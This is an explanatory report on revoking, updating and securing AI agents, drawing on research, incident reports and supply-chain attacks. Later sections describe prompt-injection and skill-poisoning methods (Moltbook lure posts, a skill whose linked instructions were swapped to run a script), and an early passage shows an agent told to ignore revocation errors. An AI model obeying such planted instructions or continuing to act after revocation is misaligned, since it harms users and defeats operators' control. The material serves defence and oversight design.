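When Deochake tested revocation with these settings, the run-on was 39.2 seconds. In a trial with shorter settings and a limit of 20 seconds, five sub-agents running on GPT-4o-mini made 48 calls in the 11.9 seconds after their parent stopped, and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired. In another test, stopping the top agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents cut off the other 48 within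 16 seconds.

One of Deochake's experiments bears on whether revocation requires the agent's consent. Deochake told an agent to ignore all authentication errors and keep going. When the only safeguards were in the agent's own software, it made 20 successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the service refused all ten of the agent's attempts.

The proof assumes that clocks roughly agree, that services already hold the parent's public key, and that the private key sits in hardware that nobody can extract it from. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow lets a sub-agent continue for up to 70 seconds. A thief with the private key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator can end the permission only by getting a message to every service, which brings back the delivery problem. The 40 seconds start only when the operator stops the parent, and noticing the fault may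 take far longer. OpenAI took about two days to see that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

The drawback of this speed is that healthy agents also stop if their heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds, because the service cannot tell a lost connection from a revocation. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats at random caused wrong refusals in only 0.15% of attempts, but a real outage loses all of them together. To reduce wrong refusals, Deochake suggests handing out heartbeats in advance or adding a grace period. Both weaken safety, although Deochake says they do not. A grace period adds its full length to the run-on time, and a sub-agent that already holds the next hour's heartbeats can work for an hour after its parent stops. Changing the heartbeat key would cancel them early, but only at services that are told about the change.

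### Which agents should lose the permission?

Stopping a parent stops everything below it, which may be too much. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent and its accounts agent both send documents to a shared translation agent. If the purchasing manager withdraws her agent's permission to use the translation agent, it is unclear whether the translation agent should stop, because the accounts agent still uses it.

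Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact answer for withdrawing a single link between two agents. If *G* is the network of delegations, *e* is the withdrawn link and reach(*G*) is the set of all agents that some chain of permission leads to, then

agents that lose permission = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

So an agent loses its permission only if every chain leading to it ran through the withdrawn link. The translation agent keeps working because the accounts agent still has a valid link to it. A system that revoked everything below the withdrawn link would have shut down the translation agent. If a chain continued into another company, a system that could track only the wholesaler's own agents would leave the agents there running even after they had lost their permission.

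When several links are withdrawn at once, the system also has to remove all of them before it calculates which agents are still reachable. If purchasing and accounts both withdraw their links at the same moment and the system considers each request separately, the other link will still be in place each time. The system will then revoke nothing, although the translation agent has lost both its permissions.

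Such sharing was common in the workflows that Liu and colleagues ran on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of 25 cases, at least one agent had more than one parent. They ran each case 20 times and found 320 instances in which revoking the whole branch would have shut down an agent that had another valid permission. The exact rule kept the agent running in all of them. The rule assumes that one surviving chain is enough, so it does not suit actions that need two approvals. It also suits the end of a working relationship better than an emergency. If an attacker has taken over the translation agent, the operator should cancel every permission it holds, whoever granted it.

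Agents that copy or rewrite themselves make the network harder to track. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and makes two copies of itself. If each copy inherits the permission, the pair can spend 200. A copy that was offline when the administrator revoked the original may reconnect and use a stored permission. Rolling an agent back to an earlier version can also restore a permission that the administrator has since withdrawn. Zhu and Wang propose a central ledger that gives every copy its own number and divides the remaining budget among them. A restored version counts as a new agent and needs a new decision. Services consult the ledger before every protected action, so they catch a copy that missed the revocation when it next attempts one. But no copy can take a protected action while the ledger is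 down, which makes the ledger a single point of failure too.

### Establishing that nothing is left

None of this deals with the payment that the bank has already accepted for Friday. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang define a stricter goal, root-scoped quiescence, which means that no new action can start under a particular grant of permission, though work under other grants may continue.

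The procedure first retires the grant in the ledger that records grants, so nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each outside service then sets up a fence, after which it refuses any new action that depends on the old grant, and lists what it accepted earlier. The services must account for every leftover item, such as a queued job or a scheduled payment, as finished, closed, accepted before the fence or transferred to another valid grant. They must also match every message sent with an outcome at the other end, because a message in transit appears on neither side's list of open work. A separate program compares the signed statements and reports the result as quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. If a service never answers, the result stays indeterminate however long the administrator waits.

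Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the procedure never reports quiescence while the old grant can still produce a new action. The hardest assumption to meet is that the administrator has a complete list of the services the agent's work can reach, and that each service can set up a fence. Nobody could draw up that list for an agent with free access to the web.

In tests of the logic on simulated services, all 17 scenarios came out as predicted. Two runs that only cancelled the task, and one that retired the grant without setting up fences, let a scheduled action through. Two runs that retired the grant and set up fences blocked it. However, the procedure does not undo anything. If the bank made its last check on Wednesday, Friday's payment counts as accepted before the fence, but the administrator learns of it and can ask the bank to cancel it.

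### How long should a lease last?

A short lease limits how long a revoked agent can keep running, but it also makes the fleet stop sooner when the central source fails. Suppose agents have leases of *L* hours, their expiry times are spread evenly, and each agent renews only when its lease expires. If the operator revokes *R* agents by refusing to renew their leases, those agents have an average of *L*/2 hours left, so they run for a total of *R* × *L*/2 agent-hours before stopping.

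Now suppose that the central source is down for *T* hours. If *T* is at least as long as *L*, every agent's lease expires during the outage. Each agent works for *L*/2 hours on average and then stands idle for the rest:

idle time = *N* × (*T* − *L*/2)

If *T* is shorter than *L*, only a fraction *T*/*L* of the leases expire during the outage, and those agents stand idle for *T*/2 hours on average:

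idle time = *N* × (*T*/*L*) × (*T*/2) = *N* × *T*²/(2*L*)

For a fleet of 10,000 agents, with 100 revoked and an outage of three hours, the formulas give:

| Lease | Run-on of 100 revoked agents | Idle time in a three-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100 × 0.125 = 12.5 agent-hours | 10,000 × (3 − 0.125) = 28,750 agent-hours |
| 1 hour | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 10,000 × (3 − 0.5) = 25,000 |
| 6 hours | 100 × 3 = 300 | 10,000 × 9/12 = 7,500 |
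| 24 hours | 100 × 12 = 1,200 | 10,000 × 9/48 = 1,875 |

Shortening leases from 24 hours to 15 minutes prevents 1,187.5 agent-hours of unwanted activity in each revocation but adds 26,875 idle agent-hours to each outage. If the operator expects equal numbers of revocations and outages of these sizes, the shorter lease is worthwhile when an hour of activity by a revoked agent does more than about 23 times as much damage as an idle hour. An agent that pays forged invoices could easily do that much damage, but one that sorts newsletters would not.

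Renewing early helps with short outages. If agents with 15-minute leases renew every five minutes, they always have between 10 and 15 minutes left, so a ten-minute outage causes no downtime. If they renewed only at expiry, it would cause about 556 agent-hours of downtime. However, early renewal also lets the 100 revoked agents keep running for a total of 20.8 agent-hours instead of 12.5. It makes little difference to a three-hour outage, which still causes about 27,900 agent-hours of downtime.

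The calculation also assumes that agents resume work as soon as the source returns. With 15-minute leases, all 10,000 agents would request renewal at that moment, which might bring the source down again. With 24-hour leases, 1,250 would request it.

### Stopping, carrying on or doing less

Claude Code mostly fails open. If a copy cannot fetch the employer's central settings at startup, it uses those from its last successful fetch. If it has never fetched any settings, it starts without them and shows a warning in interactive sessions. Employers can instead make the program exit if the fetch fails. Anthropic exempts the login commands because expired login details may have caused the failure, and users need a way to log back in.

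According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the program reads even the strict option only when a session starts, and a failed hourly refresh never stops a session that is already running. If the wholesaler's manager withdraws a local permission while laptops cannot fetch the settings, the agents already running on them keep it. To stop those agents promptly, she has to cancel a key that an outside service checks.

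No default suits every case, partly because an agent that loses contact with the central source cannot determine why. If agents fail closed, meaning they stop when they lose contact, anyone who can block the source can stop the whole fleet, and an expired certificate can do the same by accident. Letting agents fail open allows anyone who can block a revocation to keep a revoked agent running.

Designers can also choose something in between. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes a system for agents that manage computing infrastructure. When the system cannot get an up-to-date list of revocations, it rejects high-consequence actions but may use a stored list for other actions for a limited time. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a scientific computing product from Metere's own company, Enclawed. The product pauses a running simulation when its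 lease lapses, resumes it when the lease returns, and kills it if the hardware reports tampering. A paused simulation loses time but keeps its results so far.

Whether an agent should keep working when it can't reach the central source depends on what happens if it stops. An email agent can usually stop without much harm, because a late reply is only a nuisance, while a message to the wrong person is hard to take back. It could keep sorting mail and drafting replies during an outage, then send them later.

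A hospital agent might watch patients' readings, alert nurses and adjust drug doses within limits set by a doctor. If it loses contact with the central source, it should continue the alerts, leave each dose at the last level a doctor approved, and tell the staff that it has stopped adjusting doses. Stopping completely would end the alerts, and continuing to adjust doses could mean acting on a permission the hospital had just revoked. Staff must be able to take over the adjustments, because the reduced mode is dangerous if nobody can make them.

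A moving car that stops as soon as its lease lapses may block a junction or cause a collision. It needs to keep its permission to steer and brake until it has parked, and it has to be able to find a place to park without help. The expired lease could still prevent it from starting another trip.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask for remote confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots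 in waves. It did not say how many cars had stalled or how long they were stalled.

By this account, Waymo's central source was overloaded rather than unreachable. Requests for help can back up quickly. Suppose a team can answer 30 requests a minute and normally gets 10, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 40, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits 20 minutes. The team has ample spare capacity when cars need help at different times, but the power cut makes many of them need it at once.

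A state that is safe for one car may be bad for the fleet. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, but it also means relying more on the cars' own decisions in unusual conditions.

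## What happens with agents that nobody can update?

Waymo could change how its cars treat dark traffic lights because every car still took updates from the company. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies people have downloaded. Suppose the furniture wholesaler had put an open-weight model on its clerks' laptops, and the developer then discovered that it follows payment instructions hidden in scanned invoices. The developer could publish a better model, warn users, change the licence and ask websites to remove the old files, but the laptops would keep running the old model until somebody at the wholesaler replaced it.

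### Weights after release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew, with its gpt-oss-120b, which it cannot withdraw. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

A successor helps only the people who install it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot guarantee that anyone will. Taking files off a website does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. Changing the licence does even less. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants its rights irrevocably, so stricter terms could cover only later versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that use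 restrictions do not reliably survive when people modify a model and upload the result.

The developer usually does not know who is running the model or what they have done to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that someone who downloads the model can, without the developer's knowledge, retrain it, remove its safeguards, build it into an agent and pass it on. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training.

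Precautions therefore have to come before release. Tse and colleagues rate filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, although a user can still supply the material in a prompt. A developer can also delay publishing the weights so that it can still recall the model. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for testing, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

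### When updating is left to the owner

Owners can still update the agents they hold, so much depends on whether they do. The best-known warning that they may not is Mirai, a 2016 botnet (a network of hijacked machines that an attacker commands). It took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 common factory-set logins. In October 2016 attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device soon caught it again unless the owner changed the password, which some devices did not allow. Owners had little reason to change it, because their devices still worked and the damage fell on other people.

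WordPress, the software behind many of the world's websites, is a more recent comparison, because its developers can push some updates to servers they do not own. On 17 July 2026 they fixed two flaws that together let a stranger run code on a site. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by the security company Wordfence, reports that they also forced the update onto affected sites. Attacks began within about ninety minutes, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, an alert from UT Austin RSOC, a university security centre. The centre adds that many university sites were built by people who have since graduated, on servers missing from any inventory. Such sites have nobody left to update them manually. In *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026), Wordfence expected that the large majority of sites were no longer vulnerable, though it had not measured this.

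Burst Statistics, a WordPress add-on that also had a serious flaw, had no such push. Daily Security Review's *Burst Statistics CVE-2026-8181 Draws 7,400 Attacks in 24 Hours* reports that two days after the fix came out in May 2026, Wordfence estimated that 115,000 of about 200,000 sites still lacked it. Wordfence inferred this from download counts, so the figure is rough.

Few owners of self-hosted model servers seem to update them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) spent a year scanning the internet daily for servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. For each of five known security flaws, they listed the servers running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study, between about two months and a year later. Depending on the flaw, 0.43–2.90% had upgraded, 30–65% had disappeared, and the rest were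 still running an outdated version.

The share of outdated servers often fell anyway, because old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software. The share without the fix for one flaw, which let people bypass a login check, dropped from 61% to 41% in two months. From that drop alone, it would look as if owners were patching. The most common version over the whole year was 0.1.33, a 2024 release with a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server, which the next release fixed.

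Xu and colleagues identified servers by internet address, so they would count a server as gone if its owner upgraded it and moved it to a new address. They also saw only servers open to the public internet, whose owners are probably less careful than most. Even so, 2.90% is very low for the best of five cases.

Organisations have reasons besides neglect for leaving updates uninstalled. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) found that they also do so because they lack staff, have had bad patches before or doubt that anyone will exploit the flaw. Website owners interviewed for *The Unusual Suspects*, a study of outdated WordPress sites, also mentioned cost and the risk that an update would break something. The faulty updates to GPT-4o and Claude Code make the worry about breakage hard to dismiss.

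### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that spread rapidly in January 2026. Its harness runs on the user's own machine and usually calls a hosted model. The agent can read files, send messages and shop online. The security company Palo Alto Networks warned that, to work as intended, OpenClaw needs passwords, browser history and access to all the files on the computer (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*).

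On 29 January the project fixed a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the user's access token and run commands through the agent. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, this worked even on agents that accepted connections only from their own computer, because the user's browser made the connection. HEAL Security reports that the security company SecurityScorecard later scanned for agents and found that 78% of those it could see were running versions from before the fix. The scan was in the news by 9 February, so their owners had had at most eleven days to update.

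Nobody knows how many such agents there are. These are the main counts of copies that anyone on the internet could reach:

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Reachable copies | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys, from its own scan | 21,639 | Most asked for an access token |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE, from SecurityScorecard's scan | 40,214 at 28,663 addresses | 63% vulnerable; 12,812 open to remote takeover |
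| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from a Censys scan | 63,070 | All answered a probe that day |
| Late March | *ASTELD*, from published reports | Over 500,000 | Over 15,000 open to remote takeover |

The two counts from late March differ by a factor of eight, so they cannot establish a trend. CyberDesserts writes that exposure fell sharply after February, yet its figure is higher than SecurityScorecard's February count. The counts of agents open to remote takeover are closer, at roughly 13,000 and 15,000. None of the counts include agents that can't be reached from the internet, though the January flaw affected those too.

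Even a careful owner would have struggled to keep up with the security advisories against OpenClaw. Researchers filed 470 of them between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026).

### The case for local control

People who run their own agents have good reasons to keep others from changing them. The first is that a downloaded model keeps working after its developer loses interest or goes bankrupt. By contrast, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model at once. Xu and colleagues found copies of older models such as Llama 3 on 360 of the 362 days they scanned. Some owners presumably kept a model because it suited them, but others may have forgotten that the server existed.

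Local owners also avoid changes they did not ask for, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A company that runs its own model can test a new version on last month's invoices and keep the old one if the new one makes more mistakes. This is a strong argument for local control, because a central update can spoil an agent that was working well.

Privacy is another reason, and for some users it is the deciding one. A clinic can process patients' records without an internet connection and without sending them to another company. This privacy depends on competent setup. Ollama has no built-in login, and its official version for Docker, a widely used system for packaging software, accepts connections from any network by default. Over the year, Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses where Ollama was open to strangers.

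People who run models locally also want to inspect and repair them without asking permission. Tse and colleagues describe security teams that adapt open-weight models on their own machines to respond faster to attacks, and communities that retrain models for languages the big developers neglect. Z.AI, a co-author of the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in this argument, but the examples are plausible. Open code also helps people find flaws, as OpenClaw's 470 advisories suggest, though someone still has to install each published repair.

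Critics of local control reply that a dangerous flaw can stay in use for years after everyone knows about it. The evidence from Ollama and Mirai supports them. How much this matters depends on who gets hurt. If a historian uses an outdated model offline to transcribe old letters, its mistakes harm only her, so nobody else has much claim to overrule her. But an outdated agent that holds passwords and accepts commands from the internet can be used to attack other people, as cameras infected with Mirai were in 2016. The case for letting the owner ignore updates is much weaker for such an agent.

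Running an agent locally does not always make it independent. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* points out that OpenClaw users who connected their agents to Moltbook, a social network for agents, accepted instructions from a platform with one central maintainer. Someone who hijacked the platform could have steered many agents that users thought of as their own.

### What European law requires

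The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Under the 2024 text, most other duties, including those on updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

In Annex I to the Act, the European Union requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, these must install automatically by default within an appropriate time. Users must get notice of updates, a clear and easy way to opt out, and the option to postpone. Recital 56 adds that products should let users approve an installation as the final step. It exempts products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as those for professional networks, so the wholesaler's agents might not need them.

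The Act is a sensible compromise for consumer products, because owners who forget about updates still get the fixes and those who don't want them can refuse. It would not help with owners who opt out and then lose interest. It also covers only security vulnerabilities, which might include a model's tendency to obey commands hidden in an invoice but not its tendency to flatter its user.

The Act's definition of a product includes software, along with any remote data processing that the product needs and the manufacturer is responsible for. A commercial agent program that people install on their laptops fits that definition, and the hosted model behind it may too if the same company supplies both. The manufacturer's duties apply to free open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially, so they probably would not cover a volunteer project like the early OpenClaw. It is less clear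 whether weights published alone count as software, since the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses.

### Between central and local control

In one intermediate design, the centre proposes an update and the owner approves it. Programmers already work this way with bots that spot an outdated component and draft the change for a person to accept. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined security updates in projects that use Maven, a system for managing Java components. Projects adopted updates proposed by bots in 9 days, compared with 89 days for those proposed by developers. Teams that use bots may be more diligent anyway, so the bots may not explain the whole difference. Even so, owners kept their veto and most of the delay disappeared, though nine days is still far too long for a flaw that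 attackers exploit within ninety minutes.

Approval also means less for weights than for code. A clerk who sees "model version 7 is available" cannot judge whether version 7 pays forged invoices. An organisation can deal with this by running its own update server:

1. The wholesaler's IT department downloads a new model or a new version of the agent program.
2. It tests the new version on past invoices, including known forgeries.
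3. If the results are good, it puts the version on a server inside the company, and the laptops take updates only from there.
4. It keeps the previous version so that it can go back.

The developer can no longer change the laptops directly, and the wholesaler can keep a model for as long as it likes. But the department's server is now a central source for 300 agents, with the same dangers on a smaller scale. Testing also delays fixes for known flaws. WordPress.org accepted a similar delay in June 2026, when it began holding new releases of add-ons for about 24 hours before distributing them. Patchstack, a security company, found that the hold helps against tampered updates but slows urgent fixes.

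In another design, the weights stay local while someone else controls the agent's permissions. The wholesaler's agents could run on its own laptops but need a short lease from the bank to make payments. If someone found a serious flaw, the bank could stop renewing the leases until the wholesaler installed a fix. The wholesaler would keep its model and its privacy. However, the bank would have to take the wholesaler's word that the fix was installed, because a program on someone else's machine can report a false version number. Cancelling the lease also wouldn't prevent harm that needs no permission, such as writing convincing scam emails.

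Tse and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the weights are encrypted and a chip will run them only after an authorised party supplies a key. This would let a developer publish a model and still switch it off later. Local users would lose the continuity they value, since a lost key or a bankrupt developer could make the model unusable everywhere. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model, and it would have to keep the decrypted weights from ever leaving the chip, because if one user copied them out, that copy would run without a key.

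## What have attackers done with control of an update channel?

Attackers have sent several malicious updates through official channels since 2017. They mostly got in by ordinary means, such as an administrator's password or a supplier's key, and the receiving machines accepted the updates because they came from the usual source. Owners who don't install updates avoid these attacks, but their software keeps its old flaws.

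### Three older attacks

Many Ukrainian companies file their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. In 2017 attackers logged in to its maker's update server with an administrator's stolen password, according to the security company Cisco Talos. ESET, another security company, found that at least three updates contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to give the computer commands. The first of these updates came out on 14 April, and customers' computers installed them because they came from the maker's own server. On 27 June the attackers used the backdoor to send out NotPetya, a program that scrambled the contents of disks and demanded a ransom. Paying could not recover the data because the attackers had kept no way to unscramble it.

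It is unclear how many of M.E.Doc's users received the backdoor. One computer with the backdoor was enough to infect a company, since NotPetya spread through office networks by itself, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine on the first day and found infections in 64 other countries. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It recovered its central directory of users and machines only because a power cut had disconnected one server in Ghana before NotPetya reached it. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

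The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which makes the network management program Orion, was much quieter. Nobody has established how the attackers first got into the company, but they reached the server that turned Orion's source code into a finished program. Their software waited for that process to start, swapped in one altered file, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, so it reached customers with a valid signature.

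Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered versions, which SolarWinds had begun to distribute in March 2020. The backdoor lay idle for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who chose which victims to spy on. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among these victims, or roughly 0.6% of those who had installed the backdoor. One of the companies, the security firm FireEye, discovered the attack in December after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

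On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on Viasat's satellite internet service. By Viasat's account, they got in through a misconfigured VPN device (a gateway that lets staff connect from outside) and moved to the part of the network from which operators manage the modems. From there they sent genuine management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. The modems executed the commands because they came from the management network. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. In Germany, operators could no longer monitor 5,800 wind turbines remotely, although the turbines kept generating power automatically.

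The SolarWinds attackers had to take further action to harm a customer who had installed the update, and they left more than 99% of the infected customers alone. In the Viasat attack, the command itself did the damage, so almost every modem that received it stopped working.

### The wiping of Stryker's devices

Companies that manage staff laptops and phones centrally usually have a command that erases a device remotely, as a safety measure to stop thieves from reading its data. On 11 March 2026, attackers used this command against Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment.

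A source with knowledge of the attack on Stryker told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for managing devices, to remotely wipe every device connected to it. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, a summary by Thailand's government response team, gives a preliminary account in which the attackers took over administrators' accounts, created new accounts with the highest level of access, and used those to send the wipe commands. Investigators found no malware, and the phones and laptops were carrying out commands from the management service.

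Handala, a group with links to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems in the attack on Stryker. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, put the number in the tens of thousands. According to Fixed Intel, a site that reposts security news, an unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that nearly 80,000 devices were wiped within three hours. Tens of thousands is the safest estimate, because the attackers had reason to exaggerate and the other two figures are consistent with each other.

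Employees who had enrolled their own phones to read work email lost personal data too. Stryker's medical devices kept working, but hospitals temporarily had to place orders by hand through sales representatives. About a month after the attack, Stryker announced that it had fully restored its operations (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*). The company expected no material effect on its forecast for the year, though Cybersecurity Dive reports a material effect on first-quarter earnings.

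### The tampered extension at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents. Users can add extensions from Cursor's own marketplace, which serves cached copies from Open VSX, a public registry. One of these extensions is Anthropic's Claude Code, so Cursor's marketplace is part of the update channel for another company's agent.

On 29 October 2026 some users who requested that extension received a copy that Anthropic had not published. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, which came out two weeks later, the attack developed as follows:

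1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for customers. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy data from a storage area that Cursor shared with Fireworks. The data included traces, which are records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to train models on them.
3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff worked with, and found old source code, support emails and further credentials there.
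4. One stolen credential gave access to the marketplace's cache, where the attacker placed tampered copies of the Claude Code extension.
5. The marketplace handed those copies to users who requested the affected versions.

The first key could read data but not change anything Cursor distributed, so a security team might reasonably have ranked it as a minor risk. It was dangerous because it gave access to traces, which are records of coding agents' sessions and may preserve the passwords and keys the agents handled. Cursor says the traces exposed credentials from less than 0.01% of its customers. Those credentials were enough to get the attacker to the next step.

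Cursor lists its discovery of the intrusion before the tampering with the extension. If events happened in that order, the company was already cancelling credentials on 29 October but had not yet cancelled the one that gave access to the cache. Cancelling an agent's access is similarly difficult when nobody has a full list of the credentials derived from it.

The chain may have started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions at Fireworks, one discovered on 6 October and another on 23 and 24 October. The second began at that provider. Cursor does not say which intrusion exposed its key. If the second did, a user of Anthropic's extension depended on the security of a cloud provider three companies away.

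The tampered copies were available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested them, so no more than that received the malware. Cursor has not published a count of infected computers.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the malware collected details such as the user name, the operating system and the email address that the user attached to code, and sent them to the attacker's server. It also added the attacker's key to the computer's list of keys accepted for remote login, and installed background scripts that kept trying to open a connection through which the attacker could log in.

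The remote login failed on most machines. A computer accepts remote logins only if it is running a particular service, and the extension did not normally have the administrator rights needed to turn that service on. Cursor also attributes the failure partly to errors in the malicious code. The attacker still learned a good deal about the affected computers, and a more careful attacker could have read users' files or the credentials their agents used.

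Removing the extension did not remove the scripts or the attacker's key, which were separate from it. Cursor published a program to remove them and told users to use a different, trusted computer to change every credential that the affected one could reach. The hosting company shut down the attacker's server, so the scripts could no longer connect to it. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313 of the extension, and the later report added 2.1.312. A user who checked only the version number might have wrongly concluded that the computer was clean.

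The attack did not compromise Cursor's own editor, its official updates, or the keys that sign its releases. Cursor keeps the code for the editor and updates in a separate system that the attacker never reached. Open VSX also had a clean copy of the extension throughout, and users' editors would have found the difference if they had compared the file they received with that copy. All of this comes from Cursor's account of its own failure, but the company hired outside investigators, and the details are unflattering enough to be believable.

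### Instructions that change after the user accepts them

An attacker can tamper with an agent by changing only text, whereas tampering with an ordinary program requires getting code to run on someone's computer.

To join Moltbook, the social network for agents, a user sends an agent a link to a skill file, and the agent follows the steps in it. In January 2026, one of the steps was to add a recurring task to fetch a file from Moltbook's website every four hours or more and follow its instructions. Users did not approve these later instructions. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that everyone who did this was relying on the site's owner never to turn hostile or be hacked.

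Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* tested a weaker version of this power. Researchers at Zenity, a security company, used ordinary Moltbook posts, without changing the file, to invite agents to follow a link to a page that Zenity controlled. The page only logged visits, and in less than a week it recorded over 1,000 different internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

To find out what would get the agents' attention, Zenity tested posts on its own agents, which ran on models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. Crude commands hidden in a post mostly failed, and so did posts that looked like spam. Posts that told a story and ended with an open question did better. Zenity settled on posts about a plan to connect agents into a "mesh". It ran several accounts, used them to vote the posts up, and varied the wording to avoid Moltbook's ban on duplicates.

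The 1,000 agents only followed a link, and they might have refused a bigger request, such as sending money. Internet addresses also give only a rough count of agents. But the posts reached far fewer agents than a change to the file would have. By the time of the test, agents were checking in every 30 minutes by default, and a new post stayed visible for only five to ten minutes before newer posts displaced it. If check-ins were evenly spread, an agent had a 17% to 33% chance of seeing any one post. Within half an hour, a change to the file would have reached every agent that followed the routine, from a source that its owner had told it to obey.

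The security company AIR ran a test in which the instructions changed after people had accepted them. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which claimed to design web pages with Stitch, a Google tool. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on the code-sharing site GitHub. The collection's maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. The skill told the agent to install some software by following the documentation on a website. AIR owned that website, which at first led to Google's real documentation.

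Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill, including those made by Cisco and NVIDIA. Gen Agent Trust Hub's published audit, *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 23 April, rates the skill safe, describes AIR's website as the vendor's own, and calls the installation step standard procedure. On 2 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub audited the same skill in another collection and passed it again. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on company accounts.

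AIR is the only source for that count, and it used the results to promote a skill marketplace it was about to launch. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* advises scepticism about the count for that reason. There is stronger evidence for the method than for the count, because the security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. Scanners are also inconsistent with each other, and The Next Web cites research in which seven of them agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the problems that any of them flagged.

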